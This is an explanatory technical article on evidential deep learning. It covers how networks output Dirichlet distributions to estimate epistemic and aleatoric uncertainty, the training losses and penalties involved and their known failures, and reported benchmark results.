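# Evidential deep learning and the calibration of its epistemic uncertainty

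## Two kinds of uncertainty and distributions over probabilities

Evidential deep learning is a family of methods for training a neural network to estimate how well founded each of its predictions is. While an ordinary classifier outputs one probability for each possible answer, an evidential classifier outputs a distribution over such sets of probabilities, intended to be narrow where the training data support a firm answer and wide where they do not. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced the method under this name for classification, and *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) extended it to regression, the prediction of continuous quantities such as distances. The main appeal is that it takes less computation than older ways of getting a comparable estimate, which need many networks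 or many runs of one network. Researchers disagree about whether the width of the distribution means what the method's proponents take it to mean.

### What a softmax probability leaves out

A network that sorts inputs into K classes first computes K raw scores, z_1 to z_K. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_K))

The network's class probabilities are positive and add up to one. Training adjusts the network's weights, its internal numerical parameters, to raise the probability of the correct label on the training examples. For each input, the network produces a single best guess at the class probabilities, with no indication of how precisely the data determine that guess. The probabilities add up to one even when the input fits none of the classes, so a digit classifier shown a picture of a cat still divides 100% among the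 ten digits.

Sensoy and colleagues illustrate the problem by gradually rotating an image of a handwritten 1. A standard network classifies the image correctly at small angles, but labels it a 2 between about 60 and 100 degrees and a 5 between about 110 and 130 degrees. The softmax probability of the wrong answer is high in both ranges.

A 50/50 output from a two-class network is ambiguous. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey of evidential methods, point out that the input may lie where the classes overlap and both labels occur equally often, or the network may have no basis for choosing. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the same distinction with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who does not speak Swahili might give even odds that a coin lands heads, and also even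 odds that "kichwa" means "head" and not "tail". A dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The coin is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself and which more training data does not remove. The Swahili word is an example of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and should shrink with more relevant data. The standard reference in deep learning, *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017), describes epistemic uncertainty as that "which can be explained away given enough data". Its experiments included a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The network's aleatoric uncertainty was high along object edges and for distant objects, where the image itself is unclear. Its epistemic uncertainty was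 high in visually difficult regions, including a footpath that the network failed to find.

*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty together, notes that if we knew the true class probabilities for an input exactly, no epistemic uncertainty would remain, even if several classes were still possible.

The difference between the two kinds of uncertainty matters when a system can decline to answer, pass the case to a person or ask for more data. Collecting more labels is sensible when the uncertainty comes from ignorance but wastes money when it comes from noise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the difference may not matter when the system has to answer at once, since the best answer is then the same either way.

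The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty can shift with the information available. Two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly when a second is added, in which case the apparent noise was due to missing information. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knows a coin's full physical state can predict its toss better than chance. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, accordingly treat the distinction as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

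*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a problem that shows a sharper difficulty with the phrase "given enough data". The problem has two regions, and all the training examples come from the first, where labels are fair coin flips. In the second region, one hidden bit determines every label, and nothing in the first region reveals that bit. A model predicting a label in the second region therefore faces one bit of uncertainty. None of this uncertainty is randomness, since anyone who knew the hidden bit could predict the label perfectly. More examples from the first region would never reduce it, but a single example from the second would remove it. The definition above therefore has to specify relevant data, and an uncertainty estimate that shrinks automatically as the training set grows would be wrong here.

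### Two distributions with the same mean

To express epistemic uncertainty a model needs something more than one set of probabilities. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, explain why: ordinary training selects one candidate model and discards the rest, so the resulting prediction contains no information about how many other candidates would have done nearly as well. The usual remedy is a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible predictive distributions. (Some papers call it a meta distribution or a higher-order distribution.)

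With two classes, let p be the probability of the first class. A softmax network outputs a single value of p, while a second-order distribution assigns a density to all values of p between 0 and 1. The common choice is the Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b, and a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). Its mean is m = a/(a+b), and its variance is m(1−m)/(a+b+1). The ratio of the parameters therefore determines the mean, and for a given mean, a larger sum makes the distribution narrower.

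The distributions with parameters (8, 2) and (800, 200) both have mean 0.8, so they give the same prediction for the next case. Their standard deviations are about 0.12 and 0.013, so p could easily be 0.6 or 0.95 under the first but is very close to 0.8 under the second. The same difference resolves the 50/50 ambiguity, since (1, 1) represents ignorance and (500, 500) represents a coin that someone has tested at length.

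| Beta parameters | Mean | Standard deviation | Central 95% range for p | Total uncertainty (bits) | Epistemic part (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.52 to 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.066 |
| (800, 200) | 0.8 | 0.013 | 0.77 to 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.0007 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.03 to 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| (500, 500) | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.0007 |

The last two columns use the most common way of splitting uncertainty. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the mean prediction, where entropy is a measure of unpredictability that equals one bit for a fair coin. The aleatoric part is the entropy averaged over the distribution of p. The epistemic part is the difference between the two, called mutual information. This split is disputed. Under (1, 1), nothing is known about p, yet 0.72 of the 1.00 bits count as aleatoric. Sale and colleagues review objections to the entropy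 measures and propose measures based on variance instead.

The parameters can be read as counts. The distribution starts flat, at (1, 1), and each observed case adds one to the parameter for its class. Seven cases of the first class and one of the second give (8, 2), while 799 and 199 give (800, 200). One more case of the second class then moves the mean from 0.8 to 0.73 in the small sample but hardly changes it in the large one.

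For more than two classes, the Dirichlet distribution serves the same purpose, with one positive parameter alpha_k for each of the K classes. Their total S, called the Dirichlet strength, replaces a+b. An evidential classifier is a network that outputs these parameters. In regression, the usual counterpart is the normal-inverse-gamma (NIG) distribution, over the mean and variance of a Gaussian. All of these distributions can also be described in terms of counts, but this can mislead because an evidential network's "counts" are outputs of a trained function rather than actual observations, as in the coin example. Whether they behave like counts depends on the training objective.

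### Spread from many models, or from one

Older methods obtain a spread by producing many predictions for the same input. A Bayesian neural network begins with a prior distribution over its weights, and the training data turn this into a posterior, a distribution over the weight settings that remain plausible. Each setting gives its own class probabilities, and their scatter is the second-order distribution. The exact calculation requires integrating over every possible setting of the weights, which is intractable for all but the simplest networks, so practitioners approximate it by sampling. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units in the network at prediction time and repeats the run; an illustration in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) uses 100 runs. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*,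 take a non-Bayesian approach and train several networks, five by default, from different random starting weights. An ensemble of M networks needs M times the computation, memory and storage of one. Dropout needs only one training run, but each extra pass adds computation for every input.

Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard and report that dropout tends to understate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data. However, Young proves that disagreement within an ensemble can fall to zero while real epistemic uncertainty remains, and that in another training regime it reflects little besides the scale of the random initial weights. Ensembles are therefore a strong baseline, but matching one does not show that a method's epistemic uncertainty is correct.

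An evidential network has one setting of the weights and runs once per input. Ulmer and colleagues note that it therefore has no distribution over weights from which to read epistemic uncertainty in the Bayesian sense. It relies instead on a spread that it has learned to output. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018), an early paper in the same family, calls the target of such a spread distributional uncertainty, meaning that the model is unfamiliar with the kind of input in front of it. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, count this as one form of epistemic uncertainty and argue that ignoring the uncertainty in the weights is the root cause of the method's problems.

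### The claims for evidential networks

The method's claimed advantages are separate, and a network can have one without another, although proponents tend to present them together.

1. One forward pass is enough. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) still states the claim in this form, that a single pass captures both kinds of uncertainty without sampling or ensembles. The saving in time is real. On nine regression datasets Amini and colleagues measured 0.8 to 1.2 milliseconds for the evidential network, against 2.9 to 3.8 for dropout and ensembles with five samples run in parallel. The open question is whether the cheaper estimate is as good.

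2. The spread measures epistemic uncertainty. If it does, it should narrow as relevant training data accumulates. It should also bear some relation to how much the prediction would change if the network had learned from a different sample of the same size.

3. The network can tell epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Shen and colleagues describe the intended division of labour: the mean of the second-order distribution carries the aleatoric part and the spread carries the epistemic part. Noisy labels in a well-sampled region should therefore pull the mean towards even odds and leave the spread narrow.

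4. The uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs and on errors. Ulmer and colleagues give a small example with measurements of iris flowers. For a point far from all three species, an ensemble of 50 networks and 50 dropout runs still leaned towards two of the species, while a single evidential network output an almost flat distribution.

5. The confidence is calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Of all the cases that receive a probability of 0.8, about 80% should turn out as predicted.

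Some of these conflict. A well-informed model will make many errors where two classes overlap, but a purely epistemic score should not be high there. A spread that rises on every kind of error therefore includes aleatoric uncertainty, which may help a person screening predictions but means the two kinds of uncertainty are not cleanly separated. A calibration test that uses only the mean provides little information about the spread. For example, it treats the distributions (8, 2) and (800, 200) as identical because both predict 0.8.

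### Ranking cases and measuring ignorance

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, distinguish relative from absolute uncertainty, and much of the later evidence depends on this distinction. Relative uncertainty only ranks cases, such as one image being more doubtful than another. Absolute uncertainty has a size that is meaningful on its own, such as a range that should contain the true probability.

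Many popular tests of uncertainty scores depend only on how the scores rank inputs. For example, evaluators usually measure how well the scores detect unfamiliar inputs with AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is chance. Multiplying every score by ten does not change the AUROC. It also does not affect decisions about which tenth of cases to send to a human reviewer as the most uncertain, or which examples to label next.

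Suppose a network should output (8, 2) for one input and (800, 200) for another, but instead outputs (80, 20) and (8000, 2000). The mean predictions are still 0.8 and the first input still ranks as more uncertain, so a test that checks only this ranking would not detect the error. But the standard deviations have dropped to about 0.04 and 0.004, roughly a third of what they should be. Anyone who interprets the first output as a distribution over p will wrongly rule out 0.6, which the correct output would have shown to be quite possible.

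Jürgens and colleagues conclude that evidential uncertainties have no quantitative meaning of this kind. They suggest that this is compatible with the good results many papers report, because those results depend on rankings. A good ranking is not guaranteed either. In the benchmark for their software package *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) trained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found evidential models among the worst at separating familiar images from images of a very different kind.

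## How an evidential classifier turns evidence into a Dirichlet distribution

An evidential classifier differs from an ordinary one only in its last layer and its training loss. The network still computes K raw scores, z_1 to z_K. In the original version by Sensoy and colleagues, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) then takes the place of the softmax function. It keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero, so that no class can have negative evidence. The rest is arithmetic:

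e_k = max(0, z_k)

alpha_k = e_k + 1

S = alpha_1 + ... + alpha_K

p_k = alpha_k / S

Here e_k is the evidence for class k, the alpha_k are the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution, and S is its strength. The predicted probability p_k is the mean of the distribution for class k. If there is no evidence for any class, every alpha_k equals 1, the distribution is flat, and each of the K classes gets probability 1/K.

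Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to all of them doesn't change its output. In an evidential network, adding ten to each of K positive scores raises S by 10K and narrows the Dirichlet distribution. The uncertainty estimate therefore depends on the overall size of the scores, which softmax discards.

### Belief, vacuity and the prior weight

The interpretation of these numbers comes from subjective logic, a formal system for opinions that may leave some belief uncommitted. It builds on Dempster–Shafer theory, which allows belief to go to a whole set of answers without dividing it among them. An opinion assigns a belief mass b_k to each class and the remaining mass u to the full set of classes, which amounts to "I do not know":

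b_k = e_k / S and u = K / S

These masses add up to one, and u, the uncommitted mass, is called the vacuity. The predicted probability of class k is p_k = b_k + u/K, which is the belief in that class plus an equal share of the vacuity.

Sensoy and colleagues give an example with ten classes, in which the evidence is 40 for the first class and zero for the others. The Dirichlet parameters are then (41, 1, ..., 1) and S is 50. The belief in the first class is 40/50 = 0.8 and the vacuity is 10/50 = 0.2. The predicted probability is 41/50 = 0.82 for the first class and 1/50 = 0.02 for each of the others.

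In this example the vacuity adds nothing to the predicted probability. When only one class has evidence, each of the others has probability u/K, so

top probability = 1 − u(K − 1)/K

With u = 0.2 and K = 10, this gives 0.82 again. When only one class has evidence, sorting predictions by vacuity or by top probability produces the same order. The two scores can rank predictions differently only when several classes have evidence. If the 40 units were split equally between two classes, the vacuity would still be 0.2, but the top probability would fall to 0.42.

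The "+ 1" is a special case of subjective logic's general rule, alpha_k = e_k + a_k W, where a_k is the base rate of class k (its probability before any evidence) and W is a prior weight. The original method sets a_k = 1/K and W = K, which makes the product 1, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains. With these settings, the effect of a unit of evidence depends on the number of classes. Forty units for one class give it a probability of 0.82 among ten classes, but only about 0.04 among 1,000 classes, where the vacuity is still 0.96. Reducing the vacuity to 0.2 with 1,000 classes takes 4,000 units.

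For this reason, *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) treats W as a setting to tune. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) proves that the usual choice, alpha_k = e_k + 1, minimizes a bound on its own model's error on new data. The bound limits how large the error can be, but does not show that another W would do worse on a particular dataset.

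### Three losses and a penalty

The training data contain labels but no target values for the evidence. Sensoy and colleagues therefore considered three losses that score a whole Dirichlet distribution against a single label. The table gives each loss for a true class c, and its value in the ten-class example when the favoured class is right and when it is wrong. The middle column of values is for a network that outputs no evidence. ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large arguments.

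| Loss | Formula | Favoured class right | No evidence | Favoured class wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log marginal likelihood | log S − log alpha_c | 0.20 | 2.30 | 3.91 |
| Expected cross-entropy | ψ(S) − ψ(alpha_c) | 0.20 | 2.83 | 4.48 |
| Expected squared error | see below | 0.042 | 0.98 | 1.64 |

The first loss equals −log p_c, the cross-entropy of the mean prediction, so it is the same for any two Dirichlet distributions with the same mean, even if their widths differ. The other two average a standard loss over the Dirichlet distribution, so they also depend on its width.

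Sensoy and colleagues chose the squared error because the other two produced excessively high belief masses and less stable results in their trials. With y_k equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, it splits into two parts:

loss = sum of (y_k − p_k)² + sum of p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1)

The first part is the error of the mean prediction and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. In the example, when the favoured class is right, the error is 0.036 and the variance is 0.006, which add up to the 0.042 in the table. When it is wrong, the error rises to 1.636 and the variance stays the same. Sensoy and colleagues prove that the variance part is always smaller than the error part, so fitting the labels takes priority. They also prove that the error falls when evidence for the true class grows or when the largest amount of evidence for a wrong class shrinks.

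For any fixed mean, the variance part of the loss falls as S grows, so it rewards a narrow distribution whether or not the data justify one. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* argues that this may worsen overconfidence, and removes the term. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) simplifies the objective further by approximating it with ordinary supervised losses. It reports comparable results and finds that a variant of the softmax classifier is a special case. If evidence is exp(z_k) and the "+ 1" is dropped, alpha_k/S is exactly the softmax formula.

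The last component of the objective is a penalty on misleading evidence. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that equals zero when they are identical:

penalty = lambda_t × KL( Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, ..., 1) )

The vector α̃ contains the predicted parameters, with the true class's parameter reset to 1. Evidence for the true class therefore does not affect the regularization term, while evidence for any other class moves the distribution away from the flat one and increases the term. In epoch t (the t-th pass through the training data), the regularization weight lambda_t is t/10, up to a maximum of 1. Sensoy and colleagues increase the weight gradually so that the network does not converge to the flat distribution for examples it could still learn to classify.

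At full weight, this penalty can be much larger than the loss it is added to. In the ten-class example, it is zero if the favoured class is right and about 13.4 if it is wrong, which raises the total loss for a wrong answer from 1.64 to about 15.1. Without the penalty, outputting 40 units of evidence for one class gives a lower average loss than outputting none if that class is right more than about 41% of the time. With the full penalty, the class has to be right about 94% of the time. The amount of evidence a trained network outputs therefore depends heavily on lambda as well as on the data.

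Practitioners still have to choose the weight of the KL penalty for each dataset. In *probly*, Hofman and colleagues keep the squared-error loss and the KL penalty, but they raise the penalty's weight to 1.0 over 100 epochs for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and to 0.01 over five epochs for ImageNet.

On correctly labelled examples, this objective does not limit the evidence for the true class, because the penalty excludes that evidence and the rest of the loss keeps falling as it grows. The objective also does not include the number of similar examples the network has seen. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that, as a result, the learned epistemic uncertainty may not vanish even with unlimited data.

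### Four scores from one distribution

Vacuity is only one way of reducing a Dirichlet distribution to a single number. Because it equals K/S, it ignores how the evidence is divided among the classes. Mutual information, the epistemic part of the entropy split, uses both the mean and the strength:

mutual information = − sum of p_k [ log p_k − ψ(alpha_k + 1) + ψ(S + 1) ]

Differential entropy measures how widely the density is spread over the possible sets of class probabilities, and is lower for a more concentrated density. With B(alpha) as the constant that normalizes the Dirichlet density, it is

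differential entropy = log B(alpha) + (S − K) ψ(S) − sum of (alpha_k − 1) ψ(alpha_k)

Dissonance, another quantity from subjective logic, measures conflict between classes that all have evidence. It uses the balance between two belief masses, Bal(i, j) = 1 − |b_i − b_j|/(b_i + b_j), which is 1 when they are equal and 0 when one of them is zero. Dissonance is the sum over all classes i of b_i times the average of Bal(i, j) over the other classes j, weighted by b_j.

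*Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the differences with three distributions over three classes. The first has strong evidence for one class, the second has equally strong evidence for all three, and the third has none.

| Dirichlet parameters | Entropy of the mean (bits) | Vacuity | Mutual information (bits) | Differential entropy (bits) | Dissonance |
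|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 1, 1) | 0.27 | 0.058 | 0.023 | −8.5 | 0 |
| (50, 50, 50) | 1.58 | 0.020 | 0.010 | −5.5 | 0.98 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.58 | 1 | 0.38 | −1.0 | 0 |

As in the two-class case, vacuity and dissonance can separate conflicting evidence from missing evidence, but the entropy of the mean prediction cannot. Vacuity and differential entropy give opposite uncertainty rankings for the first two rows. (50, 1, 1) has higher vacuity because it has less total evidence, but lower differential entropy because its density is concentrated in one corner of the space of possible probabilities.

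Mutual information mostly rises and falls with vacuity. When all the parameters are large, it is close to (K − 1)/(2S) with natural logarithms, which is proportional to the vacuity K/S for a fixed number of classes. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data*, prove that vacuity is always larger than mutual information and that vacuity and dissonance never add up to more than 1. They also argue that mutual information cannot be used to distinguish conflict from ignorance because it is low in both cases. The table does not support this, since mutual information is about 40 times higher for (1, 1, 1) than for (50, 50, 50).

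Zhao and colleagues tested the scores on graphs, such as citation networks of scientific papers, where the task is to assign each node to a category. Dissonance worked best for finding misclassified nodes. On the citation network Cora, a plain evidential network reached an AUROC of 0.82 with dissonance, 0.77 with entropy and 0.70 with vacuity. This would be expected if most errors occur where classes overlap.

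Zhao and colleagues report that vacuity worked best for finding nodes from categories left out of training. This held on all six datasets for their full model, which has an additional training term that lowers the expected evidence for nodes far from any labelled node. The plain evidential network was less reliable. Its vacuity was the best of its scores on four datasets, but on a graph of Amazon photo products vacuity had an AUROC of only 0.63, compared with 0.79 for entropy, and on a graph of computer products it was close to chance at 0.53. Adding the distance term to an otherwise identical model raised the AUROC on the photo graph from 0.64 to 0.93. Most of the improvement there came from giving the network information about where the labelled nodes were, which the original objective does not do.

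Ulmer and colleagues likewise argue that, for Dirichlet networks in general, the textbook shapes, such as a flat distribution for an unfamiliar input, are idealized and that ordinary training does not optimize a network to produce them.

### The original experiments

Sensoy and colleagues built their classifier on LeNet, a small convolutional network. They tested it on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10: dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. They compared it with an ordinary softmax network, dropout, a deep ensemble and several Bayesian networks.

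| Method | MNIST accuracy (%) | Five-class CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with weight decay | 99.4 | 76 |
| Dropout | 99.5 | 84 |
| Deep ensemble | 99.3 | 79 |
| Best Bayesian network | 99.3 | 84 |
| Evidential network | 99.3 | 83 |

The evidential network lost little or no accuracy on these problems, even though the accuracy figures count every prediction with a vacuity of 1 as an error. Sensoy and colleagues then discarded predictions whose vacuity exceeded a threshold. As they lowered the threshold, the accuracy of the remaining predictions rose and eventually reached 100%, so vacuity was useful for separating correct predictions from incorrect ones. However, they plotted this accuracy only for the evidential network, so the result does not show whether the top softmax probability would have worked as well. It also does not show how many predictions remained at each threshold.

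The unfamiliar inputs were images of letters from notMNIST for the digit classifiers, and images from the other five classes for the five-class CIFAR-10 classifiers. No known class is correct in either test, so the ideal output gives each one equal probability. The evidential network came much closer to this than any of the alternatives.

These comparisons measured the entropy of the mean prediction for every method, because the other methods have no vacuity. That was fair to the baselines, but a test of the mean alone reveals little about the width of the Dirichlet distribution. The comparisons also used only unfamiliar inputs, so a classifier that output nearly even probabilities for every input would have scored almost perfectly. The threshold experiment makes it unlikely that the evidential network did this, but a direct test would compare its entropy on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

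The last experiment used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the classification loss. On MNIST, dropout kept the highest accuracy under attack but remained confident in its wrong answers, while the evidential network's entropy was high when it was wrong. On the CIFAR-10 classes, the evidential network was again more uncertain about its errors than the other methods. Sensoy and colleagues left out the deep ensemble because its training already included images altered this way. The attack is designed only to change the predicted class, so the result does not show that the uncertainty would stay high under an attack designed to lower it. Later studies tried such attacks.

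A more recent experiment suggests that this higher uncertainty under attack comes largely from the KL penalty. In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) attacked evidential networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Without the penalty, vacuity stayed low even as stronger attacks reduced accuracy. With a larger penalty, vacuity rose as intended, but the network became less accurate.

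### Training examples that give no gradient

Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, found that an evidential network with ReLU and the squared-error loss reached only 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, almost 40 percentage points below a softmax network. They traced this loss of accuracy to training examples for which the network outputs no evidence, a cause that the small original experiments did not reveal.

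Training adjusts the weights by following the gradient of the loss, which passes through the output layer on its way back into the network. By the chain rule,

gradient for z_k = (change in loss per unit of e_k) × (change in e_k per unit of z_k)

If every score is negative, ReLU sets all the evidence to zero, and small changes in the scores leave it there. The second factor is then zero for every class, so the gradient is zero whatever the label. The example can leave this state only if updates from other examples happen to raise one of its scores above zero.

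This creates a conflict within the method, since zero evidence is the correct output for an example the network has learned nothing about, but the network has the most to learn from such examples. A softmax network doesn't have this problem, because the gradient for the true class's score is p_c − 1, which is close to −1 when the true class's probability p_c is very low.

Smoother functions reduce the problem without removing it. SoftPlus computes evidence as log(1 + exp(z_k)), and the exponential function computes it as exp(z_k). Neither ever reaches zero, but their slopes shrink as the evidence does. With ten classes and 0.01 units of evidence for each, the exponential function gives a gradient of about −0.009 for the true class under the first loss in the table of losses. That is about a hundredth of the −0.9 for a softmax network that gives all ten classes equal probability.

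Pandey and Yu prove that the exponential function gives larger gradients than ReLU or SoftPlus when all the scores are negative. In that region, its slope is 1 + exp(z_k) times that of SoftPlus, so at most twice as large. The difference is greater when a network assigns strong evidence to a wrong class. With 40 units of evidence for the wrong class and S = 50, the gradient pushing that class's score down is about 0.02 with SoftPlus and 0.8 with the exponential function. Gao and colleagues report that most recent work has switched from ReLU to SoftPlus or the exponential function.

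Pandey and Yu showed this failure on a deliberately simple task. They trained a LeNet without dropout on four MNIST digits, using ReLU, the squared-error loss and no KL penalty. The evidential network learned two of the digits within a few iterations, then stopped learning because its evidence for the other two had fallen to zero. Its accuracy was still 50% after 100 iterations, while a softmax network reached 100%.

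The KL penalty cannot help the model learn from such examples, because it acts only on evidence for the wrong classes, which is already zero. For other examples, it removes wrong evidence without adding any for the true class, so a strong penalty pushes more of the training set towards the region where learning stops. Pandey and Yu counted how many of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images had an average of at most 0.01 units of evidence per class, which means a vacuity of at least 0.99. With lambda at 1, the weight in the original method, the count was all 50,000 for ReLU, 29,483 for SoftPlus and 48,318 for the exponential function. The exponential function's higher count than SoftPlus fits poorly with the argument that the exponential suffers least, and suggests that a strong penalty can matter more than the choice of function.

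### Restoring the gradient

Pandey and Yu's remedy is an extra loss term, −u × log(e_c), where e_c is the evidence for the true class and the vacuity u is a fixed weight during each update. With exponential evidence, log(e_c) is the raw score z_c, so the term's gradient for that score is −u. This gradient is −1 when there is no evidence, about as strong as in a softmax network, and weakens as evidence accumulates. In the count above, the term reduced the number of images with almost no evidence from 48,318 to 30.

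The 2025 paper by Pandey, Choi and Yu generalizes the term by writing it as −u × z_c, where z_c is the raw score, and setting it to zero when z_c is positive. Because this form uses the raw score, it does not require exponential evidence. They also introduce a function that is exponential for negative scores and linear for positive ones, so that evidence does not grow exponentially when scores are large. They call the resulting networks generalized regularized evidential models.

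How much the extra term helps depends on the rest of the setup. The 2023 experiments on CIFAR-100 gave these accuracies, where the last column combines exponential evidence with the new term:

| Loss | ReLU (%) | SoftPlus (%) | Exponential (%) | With the new term (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 31.5 | 15.7 | 43.0 | 75.7 |
| Expected cross-entropy | 68.6 | 74.4 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
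| Negative log marginal likelihood | 61.3 | 74.5 | 76.1 | 76.4 |

The squared-error loss, which Sensoy and colleagues preferred for its stability on small problems, was by far the worst choice here. Pandey and Yu attribute this to the loss never exceeding 2, which means that even a badly wrong answer produces a weak correction. With exponential evidence and either logarithmic loss, most of the gap has already closed, and the new term adds only a few tenths of a percentage point. The 2025 paper reported similarly small gains on standard image sets.

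The gains were much larger when labels were scarce. With five labelled examples for each of the 100 classes and lambda set to 1, the generalized term raised accuracy from 49% to 77% for exponential evidence. It also raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.88 for separating CIFAR-100 images from SVHN, a set of house-number photos. That test scored images by their top class probability, not by vacuity, so the improvement could come entirely from better mean predictions.

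Pandey and Yu tested vacuity on the same pair of image sets, using networks trained on all of CIFAR-100. The AUROC was 0.74 with ReLU, 0.81 with SoftPlus, 0.880 with exponential evidence and 0.883 with the added term. The simplest baseline, an ordinary softmax network scored by its top probability, reached 0.867. Preventing the training failure therefore raised vacuity's AUROC from well below this baseline to slightly above it.

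Pandey, Choi and Yu found another use for vacuity when they adapted a model that restores damaged photographs of faces. The model rebuilds each part of an image by choosing one of 1,024 learned codes. Where vacuity was high, they replaced the best code with a belief-weighted mixture of the top ten. This raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of closeness to the original image, from 21.8 to 22.3 decibels. The unmodified model scored 21.9 decibels. The evidential version with ReLU failed almost completely, at 6.6 decibels.

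The added term does not determine how much evidence a network should output. Without the KL penalty, the networks were highly confident about almost all test images. As the penalty grew, they became increasingly underconfident, with or without the new term. At lambda = 1 on CIFAR-100, the generalized model was right about 70% of the time, but its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 26.4%. The evidential network without the term had a calibration error of only 1.6% because it had collapsed. Its accuracy was 34.3%, and for many images it gave all 100 classes nearly equal probabilities.

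## Dirichlet outputs learned from outlier data or density estimates

The original evidential objective has no term for inputs unlike the training data, so whether the network assigns them low evidence depends on how it happens to generalize. Prior networks address this by also training on unfamiliar inputs, called outliers, with a flat Dirichlet distribution as the target. Posterior networks estimate how densely the training examples lie around an input and calculate the evidence from that density, without using outliers.

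### Prior networks and their targets

The network in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* outputs alpha_k = exp(z_k), so its mean prediction is an ordinary softmax output. Cross-entropy training constrains only that mean and leaves the Dirichlet strength S undetermined, so the method supplies a target for the whole distribution instead. In the later version by Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, typical targets are:

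familiar input of class c: alpha_c = 101, and alpha_k = 1 for every other class

outlier: alpha_k = 1 for every class

The loss is the KL divergence between target and output, averaged over the training examples, plus a weight gamma times the same average over the outliers. With ten classes, the target vacuity is 10/110, or about 0.09, for a familiar input and 1 for an outlier. The user sets the 100 units of evidence by hand. The target is equally sharp whether the training set contains ten similar images or ten thousand, so the evidence is not a count of observations.

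KL divergence is not symmetric. The 2018 version of the method minimizes the forward divergence, KL(target ‖ output), while the 2019 version minimizes the reverse, KL(output ‖ target). For an input that always has the same label, both divergences are zero when the output matches the target, but they differ where classes overlap.

Suppose there are two classes and a kind of input that has each label half the time. Its target is (101, 1) for half of the examples and (1, 101) for the rest. The forward divergence heavily penalizes an output with little density where a target has a lot, so the best single distribution, about (0.21, 0.21), has most of its density near p = 0 and p = 1. Its strength of 0.42 is lower than the flat distribution's 2, so a familiar but ambiguous input appears even less familiar than an outlier. The reverse divergence leads to the average of the target parameters, (51,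 51), which is narrow and centred on even odds, as intended for a well-sampled region with noisy labels.

Malinin and Gales found the same pattern on an artificial problem with three overlapping classes. A network trained with the forward divergence had higher mutual information along the class boundaries than outside the data. With the reverse divergence, mutual information was low throughout the data and high outside it. The forward divergence also reduced accuracy unless they added a cross-entropy term. Without that term, the error rate on CIFAR-10 was 14.7%, compared with 7.5% for the reverse divergence and 8.0% for an ordinary network.

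### Where the outliers come from

The user of a prior network has to supply outliers and choose gamma, which sets the compromise between the targets for outliers and familiar inputs where the two are hard to tell apart. For example, if an input is equally common among the outliers and the training examples of class c, the reverse loss gives alpha_c a target of 51 when gamma is 1, and about 10 when gamma is 10.

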